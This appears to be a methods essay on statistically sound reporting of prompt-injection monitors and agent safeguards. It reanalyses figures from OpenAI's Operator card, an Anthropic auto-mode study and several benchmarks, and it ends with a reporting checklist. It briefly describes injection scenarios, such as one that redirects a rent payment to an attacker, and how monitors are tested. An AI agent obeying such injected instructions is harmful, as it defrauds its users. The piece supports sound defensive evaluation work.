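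OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports rates for its web-browsing agent, Operator, without the counts behind them. On 31 injection scenarios, the agent's susceptibility was 62% with no mitigations, 47% with only a cautionary prompt and 23% in the final version. The 23% matches 7 of 31 scenarios, but 62% and 47% don't match any whole number out of 31. The card also gives refusal rates of 100% on several sets of jailbreaks without the number of prompts in each. OpenAI warns that a perfect score in evaluation doesn't guarantee the same performance in use, but without the set sizes, readers can't calculate a lower confidence limit for these refusal rates.

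OpenAI does give the counts for Operator's prompt injection monitor, which scans the screen and pauses the agent when it detects a possible injection. The monitor missed one of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, which OpenAI reports as "99% recall". The observed recall is 98.7%, with an exact two-sided interval of 93.0% to 99.97% and a one-sided lower bound of 94.0%. The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, a false-positive rate of 0.34%.

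These intervals assume that the 77 attempts are independent and that OpenAI did not tune the monitor on them. The second assumption is doubtful. OpenAI writes that, after discoveries in one red-teaming session, it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Since 61 out of 77 is 79%, both figures may come from the same 77 attempts.

The card's 90% precision is harder to interpret. With 76 correct flags, it implies eight false flags, but the 46 false flags on harmless screens would give a precision of 62%. The 90% must therefore come from a different set of harmless items, which the card doesn't describe.

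### Rounding up to 100%

Rounding matters most near 100%, where a small change in recall is a large relative change in the miss rate. A classifier that catches 199 of 200 attacks has a recall of 99.5%, which a table of whole percentages would show as 100%. The lower bound on its recall is 97.6%, compared with 98.5% for a classifier that catches all 200.

Rounding recall can hide more misses in a large test. Mozilla.ai rounds recall to two decimal places, so a recall of 1.0 on 11,250 emails could mean anywhere from 0 to 56 misses. If the emails were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.03% with no misses and 0.62% with 56. They are not independent, because BIPIA's test half has only 75 attack texts for emails and tables. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the number of misses alongside recall.

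### Wrong labels

A few wrong labels can affect the lower bound on recall more than hundreds of extra attacks would, if the mislabeled items are attacks that were labeled harmless. For example, suppose a classifier flags all 300 items labeled as attacks and passes all 10,000 items labeled as harmless, which gives a lower bound of about 99.0%. If three of the 10,000 harmless labels (0.03%) are wrong, the classifier missed three attacks. The corrected result is 300 out of 303, and the lower bound falls to 97.5%, so the upper bound on the miss rate is two and a half times as high. The opposite error has little effect, because removing three harmless items from the 300 labeled attacks leaves 297 out of 297 and a lower bound still at about 99.0%.

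Testers are unlikely to find these errors by accident. They usually recheck the items on which the classifier and the label disagree, but here both mark the attack as harmless. To find such errors, a tester has to recheck a random sample of the passed items.

Rechecking only the misses biases the detection rate upward. A team with 297 catches out of 300 could recheck the three misses, decide that they weren't real attacks, and report 297 out of 297, even though some of those 297 might fail the same check. OpenAI counted its monitor's one miss, although it calls the case "borderline" and notes that the agent did not fall for the attack. Dropping the miss would have changed the result to 76 out of 76 and raised the lower bound from 94.0% to 96.1%.

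One protection is to fix the labels before the classifier runs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this when measuring which unneeded tool calls a defense would allow. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to adjust a standing rent payment to match a landlord's notice of an increase, and an injection tells the agent to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. The two resulting calls use the same tool with different arguments. The rule that generates each call also sets its label, and the benchmark's own checks confirm the labels for these two calls. If people have to judge the items, two of them can label each item without seeing the classifier's verdict. The report can then state how many items they disagreed on and what the bound would be if every disputed item counted against the classifier.

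### Attack success in place of recall

A low attack success rate doesn't measure recall, because an agent that ignores the injection in the rent task never proposes the attacker's payment for the defense to judge. To test the defense even when the agent is very resistant, Sharma and colleagues offer the attacker's calls directly to the defense at each point in the task where the agent could act. They count an attack as admitted if the defense allows every call the attack needs at every point where they offer it.

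They report how many attacks each defense admitted out of the number offered, because the number offered varies with the software in which the defense runs. They also measure how many necessary calls each defense lets through, since a defense that blocked everything would admit no attacks. The two measures serve the same purposes as recall and the false-positive rate.

OpenAI also reports the agent's 23% susceptibility separately from the monitor's 99% recall. OpenAI considered only one of the 31 scenarios still truly concerning, and the monitor caught it. By itself, one catch out of one supports only the claim that recall is at least 5%.

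### Comparing two classifiers on the same attacks

Readers often compare two classifiers by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. This is the wrong test if both classifiers were tested on the same attacks, because it ignores which attacks each one detected. If two classifiers miss mostly the same attacks, their results differ on only a few, and those few can be clear evidence that one is better even when the intervals overlap.

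In Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers, the testers and auto mode judged the same planted commands, so the counts allow a proper comparison. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior was of interest. Anthropic published the row and column totals of the two-by-two table and the two cells where the verdicts differed. The other two cells can be calculated by subtraction.

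| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

McNemar's test uses only the 806 cases where the tester and auto mode disagreed. The 137 dangerous commands that both blocked and the 110 that both allowed don't favor either side. If people and auto mode were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, so each side would win about 403. The exact p-value is twice the chance of six or fewer heads in 806 tosses, which is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. For large counts, a common approximation is

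(b − c)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement. Here it gives 794² / 806, or 782, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The estimated difference in recall is (800 − 6) / 1,053, or 75.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.7 points either way.

The table also shows that using the testers alongside auto mode would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, and would have caught about 16 if their catches had been independent of auto mode's.

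All these calculations treat the 1,053 cases as independent, although the number of different commands is unknown. If there were only ten different commands, and auto mode always blocked nine of them and always allowed the tenth, its recall would still be close to 89%, but the lower bound on its recall for new commands would be 60.6% instead of 87%. The comparison with people depends less on independence. If auto mode did better on every different command, six commands would be enough for a significant result, because if auto mode and people were equally good, the chance of the same one doing better on all six would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%.

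Almost any test would reach the same conclusion about a gap of 75 points, but the choice of test matters when results are close. Sistla and colleagues ran an open implementation of auto mode on their 344 attack runs in two configurations. It caught 315 with its default rules and 307 when they also gave it their security policy. The exact two-sided intervals, 88.1% to 94.3% and 85.5% to 92.3%, overlap widely. McNemar's test compares how many runs each configuration caught that the other missed. If the default configuration caught everything the other did plus eight more, those counts would be 8 and 0, and the p-value would be 0.8%. If they had no misses in common, the counts would be 37 and 29, and the p-value would be 39%. Sistla and colleagues publish only the totals, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence for a difference is. A developer can prevent this by publishing both counts.

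### Showing what a zero means

A table of zeros makes tests of very different sizes look equally convincing. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) address this problem in an appendix to *CAGE*. Their system lets an agent act on a record returned by a tool only if the action would still be safe after small errors in the record. Many of their results are zero, such as the share of approved actions that were unsafe. They audited 91 of these zeros, and for each they give the denominator, what it counts, and the upper limit of a Wilson interval. They checked the limits against the Clopper-Pearson method.

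The table gives the five examples they print, with exact one-sided bounds for comparison.

| What the denominator counts | Result | Wilson upper limit, two-sided 95% | Exact upper bound, one-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records on which the action is unsafe | 0 of 17,200 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Attack episodes | 0 of 300 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Synthetic test records | 0 of 40 | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| Approvals in a synthetic test | 0 of 24 | 13.8% | 11.7% |
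| Approvals under payment rules | 0 of 8 | 32.4% | 31.2% |

The first zero is strong evidence if the records are independent, but the last is compatible with almost one in three approvals being unsafe. The meaning of the denominator matters as much as its size. "No unsafe approvals" out of eight approvals means the system approved only eight actions, and a system that approved nothing would have no unsafe approvals either. Delattre and colleagues therefore also report the share of safe actions that their system approves. They don't adjust their 91 confidence limits for multiple comparisons, so a few could be too low by chance.

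### A checklist for reports

A reader can check a recall claim if the report states:

- the classifier's version and threshold, and whether the developers fixed both before the test;
- the attack population, how the testers drew the sample, and whether the developers had seen any of the attacks;
- the number of attacks caught and missed, and the number of independent units among them;
- every exclusion, timeout and refusal, with the reason and how the testers scored it;
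- the exact lower bound, its confidence level, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided;
- the number of false positives at the same threshold, out of how many harmless items of what kind;
- who labeled the items, whether they could see the classifier's verdicts, and how often they disagreed;
- for a comparison on the same attacks, how many each classifier caught that the other missed.

For a result with no misses, most of this fits into one sentence. The figures here are invented:

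"We froze version 2.1 of the classifier before testing it on a random sample of 300 attacks from our held-out email injections. Each attack had a different payload; we excluded none, and none timed out. The classifier flagged all 300, so its recall on that collection is at least 99.0% (exact one-sided bound, 95% confidence). At the same threshold, it flagged 12 of 4,000 harmless emails (0.3%)."
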